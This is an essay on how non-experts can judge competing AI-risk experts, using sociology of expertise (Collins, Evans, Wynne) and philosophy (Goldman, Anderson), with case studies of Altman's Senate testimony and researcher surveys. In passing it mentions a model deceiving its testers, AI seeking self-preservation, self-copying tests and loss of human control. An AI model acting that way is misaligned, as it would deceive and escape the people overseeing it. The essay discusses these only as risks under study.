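# How laypeople judge experts on AI risk: social cues and firsthand knowledge

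## Two ways an outsider can judge an expert

Very few people can check a technical claim about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), so everyone else has to decide which experts to believe. Sociologists of science studied such decisions long before they concerned AI. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the ability to judge experts or their claims meta-expertise, to distinguish it from expertise in the subject itself. Two kinds of meta-expertise need no technical knowledge. Ubiquitous discrimination draws on the everyday social understanding that every competent adult has, which makes people wary of an evasive answer or a salesman's praise for his own goods. Local discrimination draws on what someone has learned by being close to particular people, institutions or places.

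A reader who follows the news about AI at the end of 2026 might hear three people contradict one another. One is a lab leader, an executive of a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Lab leaders say that AI could be very dangerous, and they keep building it. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026).

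Safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and he says the company still has no plan for keeping a superintelligent system under human control. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board the same month, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without more robust alignment.

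Sceptics doubt forecasts of rapid AI progress, claims that AI could cause human extinction, or both. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) for his work on neural networks, has dismissed fears of extinction for years and thinks large language models are the wrong approach to reaching human-level intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long doubted that ever larger language models will produce general intelligence, though he worries about many of AI's harms.

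The groups overlap slightly, since Hubinger is paid by a lab and Christiano now helps to oversee one. Lab leaders and safety researchers also give rather similar estimates of the risk. They disagree mostly about whether anyone should keep building AI at that level of risk, while many sceptics reject the estimates altogether. The reader can't test any of this directly, because that would mean assessing, for example, whether the methods that control today's models will still work on far more capable ones.

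### Why reading is not enough

Collins doubts that outsiders can learn enough to judge an expert by studying the research, and his reasons go back to a study of laser builders. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Anybody who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. Yet, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), nobody who worked from written articles alone could make the laser fire, even though the journals contained very good information.

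The laser fails if the wire from its large capacitor to the top electrode is too long, because a long wire has too much inductance (it resists sudden changes in current). People who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Those who had visited a working laboratory had seen the capacitor held up on a metal frame, close to the electrode.

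The visitors had picked up tacit knowledge, which people acquire by spending time with those who have it and which nobody can fully write down. Collins argued in 1974 that all knowledge depends partly on it, however pure the subject. For example, a pupil who can solve equations knows that *x* means the same in chalk as in ballpoint but may stand for something different in the next problem, and no list of rules covers every such case.

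Members of a field also use tacit knowledge to decide which publications to take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, the physicist who built the first gravitational-wave detectors, published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to the waves he said he had detected in the early 1970s. It might have won him a Nobel Prize if his colleagues had accepted it. Collins, who had read the paper, asked a large number of physicists in the field about it and found that none of them had. Most had stopped believing Weber's detections about twenty years earlier, which an outsider could not have learned from the paper itself.

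Someone who reads up on AI risk is still an outsider. A paper reporting that a model deceived its testers looks much the same whether specialists consider the result important or an accident of how the test was set up.

### The table of expertises

Collins and Evans classified kinds of expertise in a "periodic table" based on the idea of tacit knowledge. One row ranks what a person can know about a specialist subject. The lowest grade is beer-mat knowledge, a fact short enough to print on a beer mat, such as how the bishop moves in chess. Next is popular understanding, followed by primary source knowledge, which a person gets from the field's own literature. The two highest grades are interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the subject competently with specialists, and contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Both require time with specialists, so a layperson who read every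 paper on AI safety would still have only primary source knowledge.

Another row of the table holds the meta-expertises. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, an online outline of the table, divides them into external and internal kinds. Ubiquitous and local discrimination are external because they rest on an understanding of people. The other three are internal and require some technical understanding: technical connoisseurship (an architect who has never laid a tile can still judge tiling), downward discrimination (a specialist can spot someone who knows less) and referred expertise (a physicist can apply experience from one field to running a project in another).

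In both external kinds of judgment, an outsider decides whom to trust and from that draws a technical conclusion about what is true. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) calls them "transmuted expertise" because they turn a social judgment into a technical one. The difficulty of the method lies in making that change.

A review of the book in *American Scientist* objected that the scheme makes sense when a single specialty is clearly relevant to a problem, but fits less well when many specialties compete. AI risk is a clear example of the second case, since specialists in machine learning, computer security, economics and philosophy all claim the subject. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the paper that launched their programme, Collins and Evans (2002) had already admitted that they had almost nothing to say about how to decide which fields are relevant. The objection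 weakens the ranking of specialist knowledge more than the social tools. A listener can notice that a chief executive is dodging a question without deciding whether economists or computer scientists are the relevant experts, but has to face that question to draw a conclusion about AI from the dodge.

### A bank, a stranger and a nuclear plant

Ubiquitous discrimination is the kind of judgment people learn from a lifetime of dealing with strangers and institutions. For example, practically every adult would put their savings in a bank rather than give them to a stranger in the street to look after, even without knowing any finance. People use the same understanding to recognize when it is time to join a run on the bank. Collins claims only that such choices turn out better than a coin toss.

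People apply the skill to experts by reading cues, the observable features of a speaker or situation that they take as signs of reliability or unreliability. Collins and Evans mentioned several in 2002, including whether the speaker seems to have integrity, whether a claim agrees with other things the speaker has said, and whether the claim is so self-serving as to cause concern.

Local discrimination is the same skill with better information, so its proponents rank it higher. Their standard example comes from *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), for which the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers in the hills of north-west England, near the Sellafield nuclear plant. In May 1986 thunderstorms brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on those hills. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned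 the movement and slaughter of sheep, and scientists assured the farmers that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks the government extended it indefinitely. About 150 farms in the area were still under restriction when Wynne published his study.

Scientists also told the farmers that the caesium came from Chernobyl, not from Sellafield. They based this on the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which rises as the material ages because caesium-134 decays much faster. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in a typical sample from Sellafield.

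Many farmers did not believe it, and when Wynne and his colleagues asked why, they talked about 1957, when a reactor at the site, then called Windscale, caught fire and burned for days. Farmers nearby had to pour away their milk for several weeks, and the authorities kept a great deal about the fire secret. The interviewers thought at first that the farmers had not answered the question, then realised that they were explaining their distrust. The farmers could not assess an isotope ratio, but they had lived beside the institution for thirty years and had seen how far its reassurances could be trusted.

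The farmers' distrust of Sellafield was separate from their knowledge of sheep, though the two are easy to confuse. A neighbour who had never owned a sheep could have shared the distrust. The farmers used their knowledge of sheep when scientists fenced some into plots to test a soil treatment. They warned that animals used to roaming the open hills would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. Collins and Evans treat this knowledge as specialist expertise, even though the farmers had no certificate for it.

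Wynne would probably disagree that the farmers were exercising a skill. He explains their trust and distrust by their social relationships and their sense of who they were. People who know an institution best often depend on it, and some of his evidence shows how this closeness can silence them. The farmers had relatives, friends and neighbours who worked at the plant, and they refused to voice their doubts in media interviews.

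### Colleagues, directors and published records

Scientists also make social judgements about one another. Collins and colleagues reproduce a list of what gravitational-wave physicists considered when weighing a colleague's results. It includes the experimenter's honesty as known from an earlier working partnership, previous failures, "inside information", the size and prestige of the university, and even nationality. Collins and Evans did not formally separate the ability to make these judgements from local discrimination in 2007, but the 2016 paper does, because people acquire it only by becoming part of the technical community. The paper calls it domain-specific discrimination.

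An AI researcher who discounts a result because she knows its author runs experiments carelessly is using domain-specific discrimination. A board member who judges a chief executive's candour is using local discrimination. He needs firsthand contact with the executive, but no knowledge of machine learning, to notice that the executive has told two directors different stories. One person can use both kinds. Christiano would use his standing in the field to judge a colleague's alignment proposal, and his seat on OpenAI's board to judge whether management keeps the directors informed. Whistle-blowers also use local discrimination. In Collins and colleagues' example, workers at a plant discover corrupt practices that prevent the technical work from being done properly, and they can recognise the dishonesty without following the science.

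A published track record is different again, because anyone can look it up. Collins and Evans put it in a separate row of their table, with credentials and experience, as a criterion for judging expertise. They prefer experience to the other two, because credentials leave out experts who have no certificate and a track record leaves out people who are new to a public debate, as the sheep farmers were in 1986. The boundary is not entirely sharp, since the 2002 paper includes a reputation for unreliable claims in what an ordinary listener may consider. Still, anyone can score a written forecast, and there are many about AI, whereas only the neighbours had the memory of 1957.

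### Competent, honest, right

A person judging an expert may be asking whether the expert is competent, honest, or right. People switch between these questions without noticing, and the Sellafield case shows the consequences.

The farmers accused the scientists of having known all along how long the contamination would last and concealing it, which is a charge of dishonesty. They also accused them of being too arrogant to admit how little they knew, which concerns the limits of their competence. These accusations cannot both be literally true. The forecast failed because the scientists' model came from observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically and keeps it out of plants. The hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so it passed back into the grass and then into the lambs. On Wynne's account, the scientists made this mistake unwittingly. They believed what they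 told the farmers, and their knowledge of caesium in clay was real.

The farmers' own theory was only partly right. Officials later admitted that about 50% of the caesium came from Chernobyl and that the rest came from other sources, including the 1957 fire and fallout from weapons tests. So the farmers were right to doubt the flat denial, but those who thought that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were mistaken. Their distrust was a good guide to how far they could rely on an official statement, but not to where the caesium had come from.

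The three questions can have different answers for AI as well. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. LeCun thinks such fears are misplaced. Few people in the field doubt that both men know the subject and mean what they say, but a listener still can't tell from this which of them is right. In the weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, many people read Hubinger's warning as fear marketing. Axios responded that influential figures in AI had been saying much the same for years. If the cynics had been right about the motive, that would have counted against Hubinger's honesty, but the danger could still have been as large as he said.

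Social judgement therefore helps most with assessing an expert's honesty, and somewhat with assessing competence. It can indicate who is right only if we also assume that honest, competent people tend to be right about the subject. A long history supports that assumption for bridges and vaccines, but for the behaviour of machines more capable than any yet built, the history is short and people interpret it differently.

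Collins and Evans accept that such judgements will sometimes fail, and ask for the best judgement available when a decision is due. They argued in 2002 that politics moves faster than scientists reach agreement, so somebody has to decide "before the scientific dust has settled". The farmers faced such a decision in the summer of 1986. They could sell contaminated lambs at a ruinous price, with some hope of compensation, or keep them and risk running out of grass. Scientists advised them to wait. Those who did lost heavily, because the contamination did not fall and the compensation was cut off for anyone who had not sold in time. Some ecologists later told Wynne that they had known the contamination would last much longer and had told the government so at the time, but that the official advisory system had ignored them. Even a farmer who had not heard that warning would have had a reason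 to sell if he remembered 1957 and therefore trusted the reassurance less.

A senator who has to vote on Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence is in a similar position. Collins's general advice, which he gave to Physics Today, is to trust scientists if there is a body of decent ones who want to get to the truth, though nobody can guarantee that they will be right. Collins and colleagues add that politicians may overrule expert advice as long as they don't misrepresent how much the experts agree. Experts on AI risk plainly disagree, and some of the best informed work for companies with a product to sell. The senator also has to judge whether these experts are the kind of scientists Collins describes.

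## Six everyday judgements and how they apply to AI risk

Voters and senators already have ways of judging salesmen and politicians, and they can try the same methods on AI experts. In 2011 Collins and Martin Weinel, a colleague at Cardiff University, examined six of these everyday judgements, each with a case where it had worked or failed. People can ask whether the speaker looks trustworthy, whether he is consistent, whether his claim is socially plausible, whether those who make it belong to science, whether scientists still take it seriously, and whether there is any evidence for it.

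### Looks and manner

The traditional test of a politician is whether anyone would buy a used car from him. Richard Nixon did notoriously badly because he had a dark shadow of beard and tended to sweat. Sir Walter Marshall, chairman of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, also did badly. After a nuclear fuel flask survived a collision with a train, he announced that this proved the Board's way of transporting fuel was safe. He wore a baggy blue-grey suit and had a "told you so" manner, and the public did not believe him.

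The distrust had some basis, since Nixon was implicated in Watergate and Marshall may have glossed over difficulties with the demonstration. But Nixon had the same face when he visited China, which Collins and Weinel count among the great things he did, and Marshall no doubt wore the same suit when he was being entirely straightforward. A person's appearance hardly changes from one statement to the next, so a listener can't use it to tell which statements to believe.

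Altman, by contrast, has the advantage of charm. Gary Marcus, who testified beside him before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, remembered him as "charming, softly spoken, eternally optimistic". Marcus wrote this in *OpenAI's Sam Altman is becoming one of the most powerful people* (2024), where he urged readers to be very afraid of Altman.

An evasive answer is a better cue than a suit because it relates to a particular statement. In *Senate Hearing 118-037*, the U.S. Senate's official record of the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then asked Altman for his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. When Blumenthal invited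 him to respond, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but he did not mention extinction.

People can notice this without understanding neural networks, but interpreting it is harder. Blumenthal had suggested that the old remark might be about jobs, so Altman may only have followed his lead. Even a listener who is sure that Altman dodged the question doesn't know which way to correct for it, because Altman could have been hiding a fear he still held or backing away from a dramatic remark he no longer believed.

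### Changes of position

British journalists accuse politicians of a "U-turn" when they change position, and Margaret Thatcher boasted that she was "not for turning". People also compare words with conduct. When David Cameron cycled to work to show off his green credentials, somebody filmed his chauffeur-driven Lexus following at a distance. The sheep farmers near Sellafield had a more serious complaint, because the experts who advised them after Chernobyl kept contradicting themselves.

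Lab leaders invite the comparison with Cameron whenever they warn about AI and then build more of it. Altman told the senators that he and his colleagues had started the company because of the prospect of serious harm. That position is coherent, though also convenient for them.

His statements about regulation are a more straightforward case. At the 2023 hearing he suggested licensing and testing requirements for AI models above a certain level of capability. He proposed that a US or global agency issue the licences, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). According to a transcript on HygoNews, he also wanted independent audits and specific tests a model would have to pass before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us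 to regulate them".

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about beating China in AI. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. When one asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, Altman said it would be "disastrous", according to Coconote's transcript. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* contrasted this with 2023, when his "number one" recommendation was a licensing agency. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that a different party was now in power.

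People should change their minds when they learn something new, so a U-turn is only sometimes a bad sign. A listener can ask what new facts the speaker offers, whether they support the new position, and whether the change goes against the speaker's interests. The main new fact about AI between the two hearings was that the models had become much more capable. Altman had tied licensing to capability in 2023, so by his own argument this should have strengthened the case for licensing. Chinese competition was a possible reason to move the other way, but the new position also suited both his company and his audience. The main guess in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* was that Altman was simply representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

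The contradiction is smaller than it looks in the headlines, because hardly anyone would endorse a process that the questioner had just called heavy-handed. Someone could also consistently want licences for a few very powerful models and oppose a broad approval system. Altman's answer to a neutral question is harder to excuse. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four executives at the hearing whether the country needed NIST, the US standards agency, to help develop standards. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), the executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave say yes, while Altman says, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

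By September 2026, Altman had become warmer towards government review. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that he called the Trump administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model "productive" and said that closer engagement with governments would matter more as AI advanced. This time there was a relevant new fact, since Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability, the kind of threshold he had talked about in 2023. However, he was speaking in an interview with the commerce secretary of the administration that was reviewing his model.

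A listener therefore has decent grounds for discounting what Altman tells officials about regulation, but not for discounting the danger itself. He could have thought AI equally dangerous in all three years and changed only his view of what to ask for, or of what he could get.

### What a hoax would require

Collins and Weinel's most reliable example of everyday judgement is the belief that the 1969 Moon landing was genuine. Physical scientists who defend it tend to mention technical details, such as the radio blackout while the spacecraft was behind the Moon, or how high the astronauts bounced. NASA could easily have faked these details, so they don't settle the question even for experts, unless those experts were on the team controlling the spacecraft. American astronauts who saw the first spacewalk on television in 1965 seriously wondered whether the Soviets had staged it.

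A better argument for a member of the public is that a conspiracy of that size would have leaked, and that the Soviet Union would have announced the fraud if it had even suspected one. The argument works because many people would have known the hidden fact, and a hostile power had the means to discover it and a motive to publish it.

This reasoning counts against the most extreme version of the claim that extinction warnings are marketing, which is that the people giving them don't believe them. University researchers and former employees would have to be part of the deception too. The reasoning can't rule out an honest mistake, though, since people can make the same mistake without coordinating. There is also no good equivalent of the Soviet silence. Sceptics would gladly expose a false alarm about extinction, but they can't check the future, and insiders can't leak the answer because they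 don't know it either.

The reasoning is more useful for facts that a company could hide today, such as a failed safety test. Its employees would know about the failure, some of them would eventually leave, and its competitors would have a reason to publicize it.

### Astrology and cold fusion

Most people in Western countries know, without having studied astronomy, that astrologers don't belong to the scientific community. Astrologers still have plenty of customers, so people often misapply this knowledge or ignore it. Collins and Weinel claim only that people who wanted science-based medicine, for example, would know how to tell it from alternative medicine.

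On AI risk, this judgement rules out almost no prominent experts. Hinton and LeCun, for example, won the same prize for the same kind of work. A listener might instead ask whether the study of extinction risk is scientific, but researchers have not agreed on an answer that the public could adopt. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) calls AI safety an "emerging science" and, in the same sentence, criticises it for putting speculative risks ahead of more immediate ones.

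Cold fusion was the claim that nuclear fusion could take place in a simple apparatus at about room temperature. By the end of the 1990s, anyone who followed the news could gather that scientists had tested it and found that it didn't work. Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the field, still believed in it. He was a Fellow of the Royal Society with a distinguished record, and he knew far more about the science than any newspaper reader. But a reader who ignored his credentials and expertise, and noticed that mainstream scientists had abandoned the idea, judged it better than he did. A scientist from another planet who had only the published papers would have struggled to work out who was right.

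Fleischmann was also perfectly consistent, which shows that consistency proves little about whether an expert is right. Collins and Weinel don't accuse him of bad science. The greatest honours in science go to people who stick with a scorned idea and turn out to be right, so a scientist can reasonably keep defending one long after a government should have stopped listening.

People can make the opposite mistake too. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, refused to provide the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV in public hospitals, citing a large scientific literature that called the drug dangerous. AZT reduces the risk that a mother will pass the virus to her child. The documents Mbeki had found were real, but he wrongly took them as evidence of a live scientific controversy. Weinel found only one peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s which argued that the risks outweighed the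 benefits, while hundreds of papers took the other side.

The judgements about astrology and cold fusion both rely on a community that has already made up its mind. The newspaper reader was right about cold fusion because the specialists had mostly finished arguing and the news reflected that. Earlier, when cold fusion was still part of ordinary science, the same reader would have had no basis for judging it.

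### What AI researchers think about extinction

AI researchers still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked 1,321 of them how likely AI progress was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

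Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he disliked having to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. Some critics also noted that Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, had received money from effective altruist funders, who have supported campaigns about existential risk.

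Dietterich's complaint about the assumption is fair for one question, about the long-run effects of such machines, but the extinction question did not include it. The median was 5% on both. Grace answers many of the other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and only about 10% had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given those effects little or very little thought, the median was also 5%.

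That last result makes it unlikely that activists produced the number. It also suggests that the number doesn't reflect much expertise, since people who have barely considered the subject give the same answer as everyone else. Another comparison suggests the same. When Grace's team asked other respondents only about extinction caused by "human inability to control" future AI, the median rose to 10%, although this is just one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more probable than all of them together. Grace says the forecasts are rough estimates. She defends collecting them because people used to assume that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and because policymakers have to rely on somebody's guess.

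O'Donovan and colleagues think asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In 2024 they asked researchers an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. The team analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of the people it invited, whereas Grace heard back from 15%.

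The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, just as a driver can accept some risk of a fatal crash and worry mostly about the traffic. Karanam, who coded most of the answers for O'Donovan's team, cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a slightly larger group named the control or alignment of AI. The researchers also disagreed about whether the technology in question, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is inevitable. About half thought it was, a quarter did not, and a quarter took neither side.

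In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. Here are four of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
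|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

A journalist could use the first row to report that experts are worried, or the second to report that many think the worry is overblown. The two percentages add up to 120, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. The wording matters a great deal when people hold such mixed views.

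Field found that the experts' answers clustered into two outlooks, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Experts with the first outlook tended to know less about AI safety ideas. Only 21% of all respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation between familiarity and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), and it could also arise because people who find the subject unconvincing don't read about it. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about standard machine learning.

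The sample was also small. Field invited 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. Around ten at most were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that paid for the study. A few different people could change their averages a lot. The split among the academics, who made up two-thirds of the sample, is better evidence that the field has not settled the matter.

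AI has advanced enormously since these surveys, but experts still disagree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which participants see one another's answers and then reconsider their own. The typical ratings of harm were fairly close together, but the experts still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. They also disagreed more about misalignment, which has no historical record, than about cybercrime, which has one.

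A person who consults a chatbot may get a different impression, because AI models agree with one another far more than the experts do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 AI models answered Grace's question. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%.

So an outsider can't treat either Hinton or LeCun as another Fleischmann. But the cold fusion judgement still has some use, because anyone can learn from a newspaper that the experts disagree. An advocate who claims that science has established the danger, or that serious researchers have dismissed it, is misinformed or misleading people.

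### Whether there is any evidence at all

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, suggested at a news conference that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) caused autism. He had slight evidence connecting autism with measles virus in the gut but none about the combined vaccine, and he still recommended giving children a separate measles vaccine. Many parents turned against MMR anyway.

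Collins and Weinel think that the public could have judged this correctly without medical knowledge. One side had no evidence, while the other had epidemiological studies that found no link. Journalists could have found this out quite easily, but they amplified the scare or, at best, gave a false impression of balance. Parents were able to make the judgement but lacked the information, which they could get only through other people.

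Some researchers make a similar accusation about extinction. One of Field's respondents said of a reading on AI risk, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." The parallel is imperfect because Wakefield's claim was about children who had already had the vaccine, so epidemiologists could look for the effect, and they didn't find it. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to study. The evidence consists of arguments and of experiments on today's models, and a listener would need technical knowledge to judge how strong either is.

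A lack of direct evidence is also a problem for both sides. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Anyone who demands a track record from Yampolskiy should demand one from LeCun too.

The question is more useful for claims about existing products. At the 2023 hearing, Altman said that GPT-4 was more likely to respond truthfully than any other widely deployed model of similar capability. Marcus told the senators that outsiders didn't know what data OpenAI had used to train it, so they couldn't properly measure how well it handled anything new. From this, a senator with no technical background could see that OpenAI had the evidence needed to check Altman's claim.

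### Too unreliable to count

Collins and Weinel were wary of most of these methods. They placed ubiquitous discrimination at the least reliable end of the social ways of judging experts, below local discrimination and well below scientists' judgements of their own colleagues. They thought it dependable only in rare, lopsided cases such as the Moon landing, and even then some people wrongly believe the landing was faked.

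Collins and colleagues were harsher in 2016. They divide a public decision about technology into a technical phase, about what is true, and a political phase, about what people want. In a table, they describe ubiquitous discrimination as "too unreliable to count as a contribution to the technical phase". They write that local discrimination could be "far more powerful". It can occasionally change the technical debate itself, as when experts throw out data because of a whistle-blower's revelations. But they think the distrust of Sellafield mainly affected how people responded to the official science and did not add to the science.

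On AI risk, this verdict is hard to dispute for the technical phase. Altman contradicted himself about licences, but that is no reason to revise an estimate of whether a superintelligent system would escape control.

Citizens still have to choose whom to believe. They vote for candidates who want to ban superintelligence or to speed it up, and they can't leave the choice to experts whose estimates of the chance of extinction range from 0% to 100%. Collins and colleagues hold that every citizen has a right to take part in the political phase. They also suggest that a panel of specialists and social scientists, nicknamed "the Owls", should tell the public how far the experts agree. On extinction, the panel would have to report that the experts disagree, so voters would still face the same choice.

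A voter who gives up the everyday methods will probably fall back on party loyalty or a guess, so the methods should be compared with those alternatives. Having to choose doesn't make the methods more accurate, but Collins and Weinel wrote in 2011 that even an imperfect judgement can be much better than one based on no expertise at all.

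## When a social cue is evidence: the philosophical arguments

A cue helps a listener only if it is more common among experts who deserve distrust than among those who don't. Philosophers disagree about whether laypeople can find many such cues. Much of their argument starts from a problem Alvin Goldman set out in *Experts* (2001).

Goldman asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none he trusts, so he can't check the experts' answers against his own, and he has no time to become an expert. Goldman compares him to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but he may be able to find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described laypeople's trust in experts as blind. Goldman thought novices could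 sometimes do better, and he looked for similar ways to check whether an expert is reliable.

### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use to judge experts: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by other experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice can't assess most of the experts' arguments directly. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can check it and exoteric if anyone can, and experts argue largely with esoteric statements. A senator can't check whether a training method will still work on a much more capable model, but he can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He is warier of speed and polish, because a witness can be coached to have both. Anyone watching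 can compare how the experts handle objections, so ubiquitous discrimination is enough, and knowing the speakers personally adds little.

A stranger can also count the experts on each side, or read the count in a newspaper, but the count may mislead. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. Outsiders can't easily tell whether experts reached their views separately. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a single fellowship programme, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than the same agreement among researchers who didn't know one another. Someone who had spent time in the programme could use local discrimination here, because they would know how freely its members argued.

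Degrees, posts and prizes show how experts judge one another, and anyone can look them up. They don't help a layperson decide whether to believe Hinton or LeCun on AI risk. Experts share franker opinions of their colleagues within the field, but only people with domain-specific discrimination, the ability to judge experts that comes from knowing their field, have access to those opinions.

Goldman regards an expert's interests as one of the easier things for a novice to discover. It is well known, for example, that Altman runs OpenAI. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot. If its members all exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding, an outsider sees only that they agree, while someone who has worked among them may have seen them exaggerating.

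Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, because a statement that only experts can check (an "esoteric" one) can become one that laypeople can check (an "exoteric" one). When he wrote, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Strangers can therefore score an expert's written forecasts, whereas it is mainly people close to the expert who can see whether they keep private promises. Forecasts of human extinction are hard to score this way, because nobody would be left to confirm one that came true.

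In *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for Australia's parliament, Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) turn much the same list into questions for politicians to ask and combine it with Collins and Evans's account of social judgement. They admit that every question has problems and recommend using the questions together.

### What anyone can look up

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more confident than Goldman. She argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can work out which scientists to trust. She says laypeople should look for people who are in a position to know the answer, say honestly what they believe, and respond to criticism from other researchers.

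She ranks people by how well placed they are to know. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree, scientists with doctorates in other fields, and scientists who trained in the field itself. The top three levels are active researchers, researchers whose findings others build on, and leaders of the field, such as Nobel prizewinners. The weight given to a person's word should rise especially steeply across these top three levels. Her signs of dishonesty include plagiarism, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Her signs of irresponsibility include avoiding peer review and repeating a claim after others have refuted it.

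A listener can spot that last fault without knowing the subject. In Anderson's example, a man who denies evolution says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged hoofed animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. Anyone can see that he hasn't addressed the fossils. If he had replied, falsely, that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have passed this test.

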